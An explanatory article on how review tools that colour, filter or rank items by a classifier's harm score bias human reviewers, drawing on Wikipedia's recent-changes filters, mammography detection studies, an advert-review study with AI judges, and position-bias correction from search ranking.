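# Presentation bias in review tools that colour, filter or rank items by a classifier's harm score

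## How a harm score reaches a reviewer

Large websites and public agencies receive more posts, edits, reports and applications than their staff can read. Many use a classifier, a program trained on past examples, to estimate how likely each item is to be harmful, and leave the decision to a person. The estimate, called a harm score, is a number from 0 to 1. Reviewers usually work from a screen where software has turned this score into a colour, a place in a queue, or a filter that hides low-scoring items. The display can change which items reviewers open and which they remove, even when the items and scores stay the same. Presentation bias is the part of that change that can't be justified by differences in how likely the items are to be harmful.

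The model first scores the item. A display rule then determines whether the reviewer sees that score as a colour, a number, a place in the queue, or not at all. The reviewer may examine the item, which means opening it or looking at it closely enough to judge it, and may then act on it by removing it, reverting it, escalating it or imposing another sanction. Most display rules depend on a threshold, a score at which the display changes. A flag is a visible mark on an item whose score has passed a threshold, and a filter is a setting that hides items whose scores fall outside a chosen range.

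Displays of this kind are common. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2021) names employment, college admissions and criminal justice as fields where software flags people by a predicted outcome and a human makes the final decision. It also describes a Reddit tool that marks posts for review using rules that moderators write, and a machine-learning system that other researchers built for Reddit communities. Child-protection hotlines, visa offices and radiology departments use similar designs. Fully automatic tools such as ClueBot NG, which removes obvious vandalism from Wikipedia, need no reviewer and so have no display that could influence one.

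### Wikipedia's recent-changes page

The path from score to reviewer is easiest to study on Wikipedia, because its code, its edits and much of its engineers' discussion are public. An edit to an article appears as one line on a page called Recent Changes, with the article's title, the time, the number of bytes added or removed, and the editor's name. Volunteers who patrol this page click a link to see the old and new text side by side. If the edit looks bad, they revert it, which restores the earlier version.

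TeBlunthuis and colleagues studied the page on 23 language editions between January 2019 and March 2020. The flags came from an interface called RCFilters, which each user had to enable in their preferences. It put a coloured dot at the left of a line and highlighted the line in the same colour: yellow for "maybe damaging", orange for "likely damaging" and red for "very likely damaging". RCFilters showed only the orange and red flags unless a patroller switched on yellow. Before reading an edit, patrollers saw the colour along with cues about the editor. An editor without an account appeared as an IP address, and a registered editor who had never made a profile page appeared as a red link instead of a blue one.

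The colours were based on scores from ORES, a service run by the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia. Its "damaging" model combines many small decision trees. Volunteers labelled some of the training edits by hand, using an interface that hid who made each edit. The engineers added edits by established editors, which they assumed were not damaging.

Designers chose to convert the continuous score into three colours. In 2016 they proposed on Wikimedia Phabricator, the foundation's public task tracker, dividing the range of scores into labelled levels so that patrollers could tell how much to trust each prediction. To set the thresholds, they needed to measure precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful items that are flagged). Lowering a threshold can only add flagged items, so recall rises or stays the same, while precision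 usually falls because the added items are less likely to be harmful.

On English Wikipedia, where about one edit in 20 has problems, the filter level that catches most bad edits also marks many sound ones. According to MediaWiki's *Help:New filters for edit review/Quality and Intent Filters*, a guide for users of the software that runs Wikipedia, the "very likely" level is right more than 90% of the time but finds only about 10% of problem edits. The "may have problems" level finds about 82% of them but is right only about 15% of the time. In a batch of 10,000 edits with 500 bad ones, the "very likely" level would mark about 55 edits, 50 of them bad. The "may have problems" level would mark about 2,700, 410 of them bad, leaving patrollers to clear roughly 2,300 sound edits.

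The levels are nested, so every "very likely" edit also belongs to the broader levels. MediaWiki therefore advises patrollers to filter broadly and highlight narrowly, so that the list includes most of the damage and the worst of it stands out. Its recipe highlights "likely" edits in yellow and "very likely" ones in red, and edits with both highlights appear in a blended orange. In the RCFilters default, however, orange marks the middle level. Two patrollers who see an orange line can therefore interpret it differently, whether the scores behind it are the same or very different.

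A level's name doesn't guarantee its precision either. In July 2018 an engineer chose the thresholds for Serbian Wikipedia and explained why in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Enable srwiki edit quality filters in RecentChanges*. The Serbian model was weaker than the engineer would have liked, so two of the three levels fell short of the usual target.

| Level | Usual target | Serbian precision | Serbian recall |
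|---|---|---|---|
| May be bad | 15% precision or 90% recall | 15.5% | 90.1% |
| Likely bad | 60% precision | 45.7% | 39.9% |
| Very likely bad | 90% precision | 75% | 17.5% |

A person had to decide how much precision to trade for recall. Holding the top level to 90% precision on Serbian Wikipedia would have cut its recall to 5.7%, which the engineer thought too low. As a result, "very likely" meant a three in four chance on Serbian Wikipedia and a better than nine in ten chance on English Wikipedia.

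A score is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency of harm, so about 70% of items scored near 0.7 should be harmful. A tool that shows the score needs calibration because reviewers will naturally read 0.7 as a 70% chance of harm. A coloured flag doesn't need a calibrated score, because engineers can use a labelled sample to find the score above which 90% of edits are damaging and set the threshold there, whatever its value.

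Checking either property requires labels that the display did not influence, which rules out Wikipedia's reverts. In the full dataset of TeBlunthuis and colleagues, patrollers and other editors reverted about 13% of edits scored close to the "maybe" threshold, 45% close to "likely" and 85% close to "very likely". This rise suggests that the scores carry real information. But the same study found that the flags themselves increased the number of reverts, so the percentages reflect both the quality of the edits and the effect of the colours.

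### Which models and filters Wikipedia uses in 2026

Wikipedia now uses two generations of model. The older "damaging" model and its companion, which estimates whether an editor acted in good faith, still supply filters on the editions that have them. Both require volunteers to label edits in each language. A newer model, language-agnostic revert risk, estimates how likely an edit is to need reverting and does not require this labelling. According to MediaWiki, it was added to the filters in 2024. The Wikimedia Foundation plans to bring it to more than 150 editions that lack the older models, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *WE 1.3.4 Roll out Revert Risk Filters to Wikis*.

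The newer filter has one level instead of three. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add revertrisk-language-agnostic to RecentChanges filters*, staff first proposed a single threshold of 0.95 for every edition. One participant said they could instead set a different threshold for each edition to reach a fixed precision, but expected this to be hard to maintain. The foundation later adopted separate thresholds. Thai Wikipedia received its filter in December 2025 with a threshold of 0.708, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Enable revertrisk filters in thwiki*. An edit with a score of 0.8 would fall outside the filter under the first proposal but inside it under the Thai setting.

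The team kept a limit of fewer than 15% false positives for the new thresholds. The rollout task does not define that phrase, which has two common meanings. If it means that up to 15% of flags may be wrong, a wiki with 500 bad edits in 10,000 could have at most 88 false flags. If it means that up to 15% of sound edits may be flagged, the same wiki could have 1,425. Anyone who audits such a tool should find out which meaning its builders used.

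The two generations also differ in what a patroller sees by default. Wikimedia's *Code Coverage* includes a 2025 copy of the source code that sets the display rules. For the "damaging" model, the code gives a default highlight colour to the user's preferred level and every stricter one. For the newer revert risk model, it adds a filter but no default colour, so on an edition with only that model, the score stays hidden until a patroller chooses to use it.

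Switching on a filter also hides edits that the model failed to score, because the code then keeps only edits that have a score in the database. When engineers ran the model over 5,000 existing edits on Thai Wikipedia, it could not score 187 of them. A filtered list would omit those 187 edits, whose risk is unknown, along with the low-scoring ones.

The rollout was incomplete in the spring of 2026. The administrators of German Wikipedia had expressed interest in the filter, but Wikimedia Phabricator listed the task as stalled because engineers had not yet created the necessary database tables. Wikimedia Phabricator also records that a fault in the servers that run the models broke the filtering of Recent Changes in February 2026. An auditor who compares reverts from different months needs a log of such outages, because patrollers saw a different display during them.

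### Two factors behind every action

An item's chance of a sanction is the product of two probabilities:

P(acted on) = P(examined) × P(acted on, given examined)

The formula holds as long as reviewers examine each item before acting on it. It fails when a reviewer bulk-deletes all the red items without opening them, so an audit should count those deletions separately.

A display can change both factors. A red mark in a column of plain lines draws the eye, so the reviewer is more likely to open that item. A filter can reduce the chance of opening the items it hides to almost zero. The mark may also influence the reviewer's judgement once the item is open. TeBlunthuis and colleagues give two possible explanations. In the first, people who must decide quickly with little evidence rely on the most visible signal, so a flag would spread the model's mistakes into human decisions. In the second,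 the flag gives patrollers a consistent standard to use instead of their own hunches, so decisions would move closer to the community's rules.

The model affects neither factor directly. If the screen doesn't show scores and the queue ignores them, replacing a poor model with an excellent one won't change which items reviewers open or remove. A better model helps only by changing which items cross the threshold and get marked. An operator can also change what reviewers see the same day by moving a threshold, without changing the model.

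Measuring the two factors separately requires a record of which items reviewers opened, but many systems record only the actions reviewers took. TeBlunthuis and colleagues used Wikipedia's public edit history, which records reverts but not views. Their estimates therefore measure only the product of the two factors, not whether a flag had its effect by drawing more patrollers to an edit or by making each one more likely to revert it.

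### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a platform receives 10,000 posts, of which 400 are harmful. The tool flags 1,000 posts, and 300 of those are harmful, so the flags have a precision of 30% and a recall of 75%. Reviewers open 90% of flagged posts and 5% of unflagged ones. Of the flagged posts they open, they act on 90% of the harmful ones and 10% of the harmless ones. For the unflagged posts they open, those rates are 80% and 4%.

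| Posts | Number | Opened | Acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, harmful | 300 | 270 | 243 |
| Flagged, harmless | 700 | 630 | 63 |
| Unflagged, harmful | 100 | 5 | 4 |
| Unflagged, harmless | 8,900 | 445 | about 18 |
| All | 10,000 | 1,350 | about 328 |

Reviewers catch 247 harmful posts, miss 153, and sanction about 81 harmless ones. The full process therefore catches 62% of harmful posts, compared with the flags' recall of 75%. A team that reports only the model's recall will overstate its results by 13 percentage points.

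In the table, reviewers sanction 10% of the harmless flagged posts they open and 4% of the harmless unflagged ones. The flag may have caused some of that difference, but posts with high scores probably also look worse, and reviewers might have been harder on them even without a flag. Only a comparison of the same posts, or nearly the same posts, under different displays can separate the two explanations.

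### Presentation effect and presentation bias

The term "presentation bias" comes from research on web search. Engineers wanted to treat clicks as evidence that a result was relevant, but people also click on a result because of where and how it appears on the page. The best-known case is position bias, the tendency to examine items near the top of a list more often, whatever their content. In a review tool, a reviewer's decision to sanction may likewise reflect how the tool presented an item as well as what the item contains.

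A presentation effect is any change in what reviewers examine or act on that the display causes while items and scores stay the same. Producing such an effect is often the whole purpose of the tool. Suppose the reviewers in the example opened the same number of posts, 1,350, but picked them at random and judged them as they now judge unflagged posts. They would open 54 harmful posts and catch about 43 of them. With the flags, they catch 247. The flags also raise the number of harmless posts they sanction from about 52 to about 81, which most platforms would accept in order to catch more harmful posts.

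Presentation bias is a presentation effect out of proportion to any difference in the likelihood of harm. Averages can hide it. A flagged post in the example is 27 times as likely to be harmful as an unflagged one (30% against 1.1%), and reviewers are 18 times as likely to open it, which looks reasonable. But suppose two posts have almost identical scores, one just above the threshold and one just below, and each has a 10% chance of being harmful. If the example's rates hold for both, the flagged post has a 16% chance of a sanction and the unflagged one has a 0.6% chance, a ratio of about 28.

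Reviewers have limited time, so some threshold is unavoidable, and some posts will always fall just below it. A sharp drop in attention at the threshold therefore does not prove that the design is bad, but it does mean that the threshold's position matters a great deal. TeBlunthuis and colleagues describe Wikipedia's thresholds as arbitrary, and report that engineers moved them over time and set them differently across languages, as models changed and communities complained. The same edit could therefore have gone unmarked one month and been flagged orange the next.

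## Choosing colours and flags

Wikipedia's Recent Changes page can show flagged and unflagged edits next to each other, and patrollers can open either. A coloured flag draws their attention to an edit and lowers the amount of evidence they want before reverting it, while the absence of a flag suggests that nothing is wrong.

Most experiments on these effects come from breast-cancer screening, where software marks suspicious spots on mammograms (breast X-rays), a practice called computer-aided detection. Many of these experiments used volunteers with no medical training, and all of them involved spotting something in an image, which is a different task from deciding whether a post is harassment. A platform can learn from their designs and warnings, but it may not see the same numbers.

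### Attention, evidence and reassurance

A mark that stands out captures attention before the viewer decides where to look. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, describe earlier work in which people kept favouring the marked spots on a mammogram even after researchers told them to ignore the marks.

Marking items helps when the mark is right, but people miss more of the targets left unmarked. Experiments in which half the images contained a target had suggested that people were more likely to miss a target if the software had missed it too. In *Worse in real life*, Drew, Guthrie and Reback (2020) tracked people's eye movements during an artificial search task modelled on mammography and found that this increase in misses was larger when targets were rare.

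Most review work is a search for rare targets. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that well under 1% of cases in cancer screening and airport baggage checks contain a target. On English Wikipedia the figure is about 5%.

The drawback of a mark also depends on when it appears. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, compared marks visible from the start with marks that appeared only after participants had searched the image themselves. Participants who searched first missed fewer cancers overall and raised no more false alarms. When the marks were optional, few people asked for them. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* (2024) also warns that people rely too heavily on marks that are present from the start. This finding applies to the page where a patroller judges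 an edit, and much less to the list, where the patroller needs the mark to choose which line to open.

A mark also changes how much evidence a reviewer wants before acting. Psychologists separate this from skill by using two quantities from signal detection theory. Let H be the share of harmful items a reviewer acts on and F the share of harmless items a reviewer acts on. Then:

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

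criterion: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a normal curve. A higher d′ means the reviewer is better at telling harmful items from harmless ones. A lower c means the reviewer needs less evidence to act, whether or not the item is harmful.

An experiment with practising radiologists shows the difference. As *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection* reports, 19 radiologists read 120 sets of film mammograms with and without marks. In 31 of the sets there was a cancer that had not been found at the original screening. The published counts give these values of d′ and c:

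| | Without marks | With marks |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers recalled (H) | 32.2% | 42.1% |
| Healthy cases recalled (F) | 16.9% | 23.9% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.71 | 0.45 |

The radiologists found more cancers, but they were hardly any better at telling cancers from healthy tissue. They had become more willing to recall patients, with or without cancer. The marks were little help, because the software marked the cancer site in only 16 of the 31 cancer cases and put marks on 73 of the 89 healthy ones. A team that reported only the extra cancers would mistake this shift in criterion for an improvement in skill.

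The absence of a mark has the opposite effect. Patterson and Kunar ran four experiments with 152 non-experts, who each looked at 300 mammograms, 30 of which showed a cancer. A warning appeared beside 20 of the 30 cancers and, wrongly, beside 90 of the 270 healthy images. The remaining images had no message in two of the experiments and an explicit all-clear, "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely", in the other two.

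Participants who saw the all-clear messages missed more cancers overall, and their miss rates differed more between warned and unwarned cancers. The messages had no comparable effect on false alarms. This is a reason for review tools to leave low-scoring items plain instead of giving them a green tick.

The absence of a warning justified some reassurance. The warning appeared on two thirds of the cancers and one third of the healthy images, so a warning should have doubled the odds of cancer and its absence should have halved them. Starting from a 10% chance, that gives about 18% with a warning and 5% without. Participants couldn't work this out because the researchers told them only that the messages would sometimes be wrong. The experiments also had no group without messages, so they can't show how many of the cancers without a warning people would have missed anyway.

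### Following the tool and ignoring it

Reviewers make an error of commission when they act on a wrongly flagged item, and an error of omission when they pass over a harmful unflagged one. Commission errors become more likely when a mark draws reviewers' attention and lowers their criterion for judging an item harmful, and omission errors become more likely when the lack of a mark reassures them. In the worked example of 10,000 posts, reviewers sanctioned 63 harmless flagged posts and let through 96 of the 100 harmful unflagged ones.

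Automation bias means following a cue, or its absence, despite available evidence that it is wrong. At most one of those 96 omissions would count, because reviewers opened only one of the posts before passing over it. They did not see the evidence in the other 95 because they had spent their limited time where harm was most likely. The 63 commission errors are more likely examples because the reviewer had each post open, but the flag may not have caused all of them, since reviewers also sanction some harmless posts that have no flag.

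Even a reviewer who knows exactly how precise the flags are can give them too much weight. Suppose a classifier flags a post because of an insult in its first line. The reviewer may count the insult as evidence and then count the flag as further evidence, even though the flag came from the same insult. A flag deserves extra weight only where the classifier uses information that the reviewer lacks or would overlook, such as the account's history.

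The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen a tool fail give its later advice less weight than its record justifies. A reviewer who opens ten flagged posts in a row and finds nothing wrong may skip the eleventh.

A high rejection rate doesn't prove that reviewers are averse to a tool. In a mammography trial by Freer and Ulissey, radiologists rejected 97.4% of the software's marks, according to the 2009 review *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*. But false marks vastly outnumber true ones in screening. If 5 women in 1,000 have cancer and the software marks all five, plus one healthy spot for every two women, only about 1% of its marks are right. The radiologists in the trial still benefited from the marks they accepted. Introducing the software raised the number of cancers found by 19.5%, while the share of women recalled rose from 6.5% to 7.7%.

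To find aversion, an auditor has to count how many correct flags reviewers dismissed. Knowing which flags were correct requires blind labels, which are judgements by people who have not seen the flag or score.

Reviewers can also rely less on a tool when they believe it is fallible. Patterson and Kunar cite an earlier experiment in which people relied less on the software's marks after researchers described it as more fallible. Training reviewers to distrust flags may therefore reduce commission errors, but reviewers could then miss some harmful items that they would have noticed only because of the flags.

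### One flag or several bands

A single flag is the simplest display and discards the most information. The table shows what a reviewer sees for three scores under five display rules. The banded display changes colour at 0.30, 0.50 and 0.80, and the verbal labels use the same bands.

| Display | Score 0.49 | Score 0.51 | Score 0.79 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flag at 0.50 | no mark | orange | orange |
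| Colour bands | yellow | orange | orange |
| Continuous shade | medium orange | almost the same orange | deep orange |
| Printed probability | 49% | 51% | 79% |
| Verbal label | "may be harmful" | "likely harmful" | "likely harmful" |

If a tool uses a single flag for scores above 0.5, items at 0.49 and 0.51 look different although their scores are almost equal, while items at 0.51 and 0.79 look the same.

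Flags can greatly exaggerate small differences in score. Suppose the scores are calibrated and spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the tool flags items above 0.5. A reviewer who sees only the flags can do no better than assume the average chance of harm for each group, which is 75% for flagged items and 25% for unflagged ones. Items scored 0.49 and 0.51 would then appear to differ by 50 percentage points, when the real difference is 2.

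Adding bands reduces the problem quickly at first. With k bands of equal width, the colours preserve 1 − 1/k² of the variance in the scores, and neighbouring bands differ by 1/k in their average chance of harm.

| Number of bands | Variance preserved | Step between neighbouring bands |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 50 points |
| 3 | 89% | 33 points |
| 4 | 94% | 25 points |
| 5 | 96% | 20 points |

On these assumptions, a fifth colour adds very little. Real harm scores usually cluster near zero, so equal-width bands would put nearly every item in the lowest band. A designer would do better to place the thresholds where the reviewer's action should change, for example from "skip" to "read" and from "read" to "read now".

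Each added band also creates another threshold, with near-identical items on either side, and another colour for reviewers to learn. On Wikipedia, the meaning of an orange line already differs between the default settings and MediaWiki's recommended recipe.

There is little evidence that an extra band changes what people do. Ridley's *Classification offers help for dismissed true-positive CAD marks* reports that a team from New York presented results on marks with two levels of suspicion at a radiology conference in 2005. The team suggested that the second level might stop mammographers from dismissing correct marks. This is a trade-press account of a conference talk, so it is only a reason to run a test.

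### Shades instead of steps

A continuous shade avoids large steps. Three laboratory experiments from 2016 tested whether that helps. Observers without special training looked at six patches of coloured dots on each screen, picked the one that looked most like a target, and rated how sure they were. A simulated detection tool gave a hint about each patch.

With binary marks, a grey ring appeared around 90% of the targets and 10% of the other patches. With graded marks, every patch had a ring, and the ring's colour was deeper the more likely the patch was to be a target. In the first experiment, with 15 observers and 150 trials per display, people were better at telling whether a screen contained a target when the marks were graded. They took about the same time with both displays.

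The second experiment, with 12 observers, included blocks in which only 10% of the screens had a target. Graded marks still had a small advantage, but it was statistically clear only against a binary mark with a low threshold, which marked 95% of the targets and 20% of the other patches.

That experiment also tested whether people use a binary mark differently when it is more often right. With a higher threshold, the marks caught 80% of the targets and wrongly marked 5% of the other patches. When targets were rare, this raised the marks' precision from about 35% to 64%, yet the observers performed no better. They showed no sign of discounting the less precise marks, though an experiment with 12 observers could easily miss a moderate effect.

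The third experiment, the most useful for a review tool, added a hybrid display that left patches below a threshold unmarked and shaded the rest by strength. The 15 observers did better with the hybrid than with binary marks, and the difference between the hybrid and shading everything was too small to be reliable. A review list could copy the hybrid by leaving low-scoring items plain and starting the shade very pale at the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, an item at 0.51 would then hardly stand out from one at 0.49.

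Shading may help less in harm review than it did in the laboratory. The researchers made the tool's hint independent of the dots' visible colour, so it always contained information that the observers couldn't get by looking. A text classifier mostly uses the same words that the moderator reads, so its score may add less. All the observers had also passed a colour-blindness test, which a platform can't assume of its reviewers.

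Symbol size can also show strength. In a 2008 study, *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, the software drew larger symbols where it estimated a higher likelihood of cancer. At the settings used, it detected about 85% of masses and 98% of calcifications, with about 2.5 false marks per set of four films. Grading the marks helps readers sort false marks like these but does not remove them.

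### Numbers and words

A printed probability preserves all the information in the score. It also draws less attention than a colour, because percentages in a column look much alike. It is therefore better suited to the page where a reviewer judges an item than to the list where they choose what to open.

Neither the dot experiments nor those of Patterson and Kunar tested a printed number, so the case for showing one relies on reasoning rather than on their results. The main objection is that a printed score, unlike a colour, needs a calibrated model. Reviewers may also set their own thresholds. One moderator might remove everything above 80% and another everything above 60%, leaving the platform with several hidden thresholds instead of one it could see and adjust.

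Word labels are easy to read but imprecise. *Forks Over Knives* (Greene, Shmueli and colleagues, 2020) describes a man named Gordon whose case reached the Supreme Court of Iowa. One tool for predicting sexual reoffending, with three categories, rated him "high-risk", while another, with five categories, rated him "average risk". Part of the disagreement may come from the tools' predictions rather than their labels, but the number of categories can produce the same result by itself. On a scale from 0 to 1, a score of 0.68 falls in the top category if the scale is divided evenly into three, but in the second from the top if it is divided evenly into five.

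Wording can change decisions even when the prediction stays the same. The warning read "Cancer Present" in two of Patterson and Kunar's experiments and "Cancer Likely" in the other two. The gap in misses between warned and unwarned cancers was wider with "Cancer Present", which suggests that people relied more on the firmer message. Yet participants who saw "Cancer Present" on suspicious images and nothing on the others missed the fewest cancers of all four groups, with no detectable rise in false alarms. An auditor who measured only the gap would have rejected the display with the fewest misses.

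Patterson and Kunar recommend testing that display in clinics, but there are good reasons not to copy it into a moderation tool. Only 20 of the 110 warnings were correct, so "Cancer Present" was false more than four times in five. The comparison also relies on a result the researchers could not explain. Participants who saw "Cancer Likely" with no all-clear messages missed more of the cancers with a warning than of those without one.

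The consequences of a wrong decision also differ between screening and moderation. A woman wrongly recalled after screening faces distress and further tests, but those tests can correct the mistake. A user whose post is wrongly removed may not get a second review. A label such as "violates policy" on a post with an 18% chance of doing so would push reviewers towards wrongly removing it.

### Reviewers with and without AI findings

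The experiments with radiologists used software that now looks dated. A more recent comparison comes from a company that generates video adverts from shops' product pages. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026) built AI "judges", models that check adverts for faults such as garbled labels, misshapen products or mispronounced words. Five of the company's reviewers assessed 120 adverts (562 scenes) with the judges' findings on screen. They had to accept or reject every finding and could add other problems they noticed.

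Two people then reviewed 60 of the same adverts with the findings hidden. On average, they marked the product as wrong in 26% of scenes. With the findings visible, a majority of reviewers had marked it wrong in 58% of scenes. One person did both reviews, two weeks apart, and marked it wrong in 57% of scenes with the findings visible and 19% with them hidden.

This gap is strikingly large given that every reviewer had to play nearly all of each advert. On Wikipedia, a flag may raise the number of reverts just because more patrollers open the edit. Here the reviewers watched the adverts either way, so the findings must have changed what they noticed within a scene or how they judged it.

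The reviewers rejected 153 of the 187 pronunciation flags (82%) but accepted 75% of the product findings. They accepted 90% of the product findings about garbled text but only 61% of those about shape, colour, logo or markings. People can check a garbled word at a glance, which may explain the difference, though the judge may also have been right more often about text.

Agarwaal and colleagues can't say how much the reviewers over-trusted the findings, because nobody made blind labels for these adverts. On 120 blind-labelled scenes from other adverts, the product judge caught 26 of 29 defective scenes and wrongly flagged 30 of 91 sound ones, a precision of 46%. Given those figures, the 75% acceptance rate is consistent with two very different interpretations.

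Suppose the judge caught defects and raised false alarms at the same rates in the main review, where it flagged 70% of scenes. Then about 65% of the scenes were defective, and about 84% of the flags were correct. In that case, the findings helped reviewers see faults they would otherwise have missed, and reviewers accepted slightly too few flags. If instead the reviewers without findings were right, only 26% of scenes were defective. At most 37% of the flags could then have been correct, and reviewers who saw the findings accepted about twice as many flags as they should have.

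The study has evidence for each reading. Lack of time doesn't explain the gap, since even in the longer reviews with findings hidden, reviewers marked only 35% of scenes, while the majority marked 65% on the same adverts. The two people who worked without findings agreed with each other only slightly better than chance, which suggests that unaided reviewers miss a lot. On the other hand, the script judge flagged seven lines in the 60 adverts, and the person who did both reviews marked all seven with the findings on screen but only one without. The other unaided reviewer marked none. Either those seven faults were very hard to see or the reviewer was following the judge.

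Fatigue may account for part of the difference. Without findings, the person who did both reviews marked 25% of scenes in the first 20 adverts, 21% in the next 20 and 12% in the last 20, while their median time per advert fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. With findings, the same person's rate stayed between 50% and 61%. The other unaided reviewer also sped up, but their marking rate did not show the same decline.

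Reviewers also found problems on their own, mostly outside the product category. The judge had already flagged 91% of the scenes in which any reviewer marked the product as wrong, though flagging 70% of scenes at random would have covered 70% of them. In 60 of the 88 reviews in which a person marked a problem with the script, the judge had found none. The company would have missed those 60 if it had asked about the script only when the judge found a problem, so the system asks every question about every advert, whatever the judges find.

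Accepting a finding copied the judge's category into the reviewer's answer, and reviewers kept that category 91% of the time. A moderation tool that fills in "spam" or "harassment" for the reviewer is likely to get a similar result. Its statistics on types of violation would then largely repeat the classifier's categories, and a model trained on those records would learn from them as if people had chosen the categories independently. Asking reviewers to pick a category before they see the model's would avoid this but would add a step.

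Other parts of the study apply less well to moderation. Faults were common in these adverts, whereas harmful posts are usually rare, and the influence of a missing flag may matter more when targets are rare. Each finding came with a written reason and a location in the video, which gives a reviewer far more to check than an orange line does. The company also set its product judge to catch nearly every defect because rejecting a false flag takes a reviewer one click. A platform can copy that setting only if its reviewers reject the false flags, since each one they accept penalises a user who did nothing wrong.

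## Setting filters and queue order

In the advert study, the AI findings influenced reviewers who were watching the adverts anyway. A filter takes effect earlier, because reviewers never see the items that score below its cutoff.

In the worked example, reviewers opened 450 of the 9,000 unflagged posts and acted on four of the 100 harmful ones among them. Suppose the platform replaces its flags with a filter that hides those 9,000 posts. Reviewers then have time to open all 1,000 remaining posts. If they judge posts as before, they act on 270 harmful posts instead of 247, and on 70 harmless ones instead of about 81. Both figures improve, but reviewers can no longer catch any of the 100 hidden harmful posts. The platform also loses the reviews of 450 unflagged posts that gave it some idea of what the classifier was missing, and would have to sample the hidden posts to recover that information.

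### A threshold that moves with the workload

A ranked queue has no visible cutoff, but reviewers stop somewhere. Suppose the 1,000 flagged posts have calibrated scores spread evenly from 0.50 down to 0.10, which gives 300 harmful posts as before, and reviewers work from the top. On Monday they review 900 posts. On Tuesday, with several reviewers ill, they review only 500 from an identical batch.

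| | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Posts opened | 900 | 500 |
| Score of the last post opened | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Harmful posts opened | 288 | 200 |
| Harmful posts left unopened | 12 | 100 |

A post scored 0.20 is ranked 750th in the queue. Reviewers open it on Monday but not on Tuesday, although nobody has changed the model or the settings.

A surge in posts raises the real threshold just as a shortage of staff does, so the threshold rises on the days when the most harmful posts arrive. If a coordinated spam attack doubles the batch to 2,000 posts with the same spread of scores, and reviewers still open 900, they stop at a score of 0.32 and leave 231 harmful posts unopened.

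Carrying unopened posts into the next day helps only if few new posts arrive that day. Reviewers open 500 posts a day, but each new batch puts about 750 more ahead of the post scored 0.20, so that post can wait indefinitely. A team can find its real threshold by recording the score of the last post opened each day.

This only works if reviewers start at the top, and many don't. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (Bajpai and Chandrasekharan, 2025) surveyed 110 volunteer Reddit moderators about the site's queue of reported and automatically filtered posts. Some moderators worked through it in order. Others looked for the most urgent or severe cases, or put reports from people ahead of automated ones. Moderators can also re-sort or filter their own view, as *Modeling the Modqueue* (Bajpai and Chandrasekharan, 2024) points out. Researchers would need intrusive tracking software to see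 what each moderator does, so the 2024 study simulated the queue and assumed that its order stayed fixed. A platform that runs its own tool can log the rank at which it displayed each item and when a reviewer opened it.

Reddit's queue is itself a filter, since a post enters it only if someone reports it or a rule catches it. *Modeling the Modqueue* cites a finding that moderators remove only about one in ten antisocial comments. That figure can't show how much of the problem is due to the queue, because it combines comments that moderators never saw with comments they saw and left up.

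### The position-based model

Reviewers may also skip items above the point where they stop. Research on web search treats skipping and stopping as separate problems. *Unifying Online and Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (2020) uses "item-selection bias" when items below some rank have no chance of being seen, and "position bias" when the chance falls with rank. Some methods that correct for position bias fail when part of the list is never seen.

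The usual description of position bias is the position-based model, which Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, applied to clicks on search results. For a review queue it reads:

P(action) = P(examined at that rank) × P(action, given examined)

This is the two-factor formula with two added assumptions: the chance that a reviewer examines an item depends only on the item's rank, and a reviewer who examines an item judges it the same way at any rank.

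Suppose reviewers remove a certain kind of post 60% of the time when they examine it. At rank 1 they examine 95% of posts, so they remove 57% of them (0.95 × 0.60). At rank 100 they examine 30%, so they remove 18% (0.30 × 0.60). Anyone who measures harm by removals will conclude that the posts at the top are about three times as harmful. Dividing each removal rate by its examination rate gives 60% at both ranks.

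The correction matters most when a platform trains its next model on reviewers' past actions, because an uncorrected model partly learns the old queue order. In simulations by Joachims and colleagues, a ranking model trained on raw clicks hardly improved with more data. A model that weighted each click by the inverse of the examination rate came close to one trained on complete human ratings. On a live search engine for scientific articles, the corrected model also beat the site's existing hand-tuned ranking.

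Dividing by a small examination rate magnifies chance variation. With 100 posts at each rank, the corrected rate of 0.60 has a margin of error of about 0.10 at rank 1 and 0.25 at rank 100. Joachims and colleagues limit this variation by setting a minimum examination rate and raising any lower rate to it. This makes the estimates steadier but introduces some bias.

They also found that overestimating a low examination rate is safer than underestimating it. Suppose the raw removal rate at rank 100 is 0.18 and the true examination rate is 0.30, so the corrected removal rate should be 0.60. If the platform assumes an examination rate of 0.45, it gets 0.40, which is too low but closer than the raw rate. If it assumes 0.15, it gets 1.20, which is impossible.

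### Estimating how often reviewers look

Search engines can't observe which results a person looked at but didn't click, so Joachims and colleagues estimated how often people examine results at each rank. For seven days, they swapped the top result with one at a rank chosen at random from 1 to 21. This put the same kind of result at many ranks, so they could attribute differences in its click rate to rank. The lowest estimated examination rate was about 12% of the rate for the top position.

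Swaps reveal only relative examination rates. In the example, they would show that reviewers examine rank 100 about 32% as often as rank 1 (0.30 ÷ 0.95). Dividing 0.18 by this ratio gives about 0.57, the removal rate the posts would have had at rank 1. To recover 0.60, the platform also needs the examination rate at rank 1.

A review tool can often log which items reviewers open. If the list shows enough text for reviewers to dismiss a post without opening it, the log will omit posts they read only in the list.

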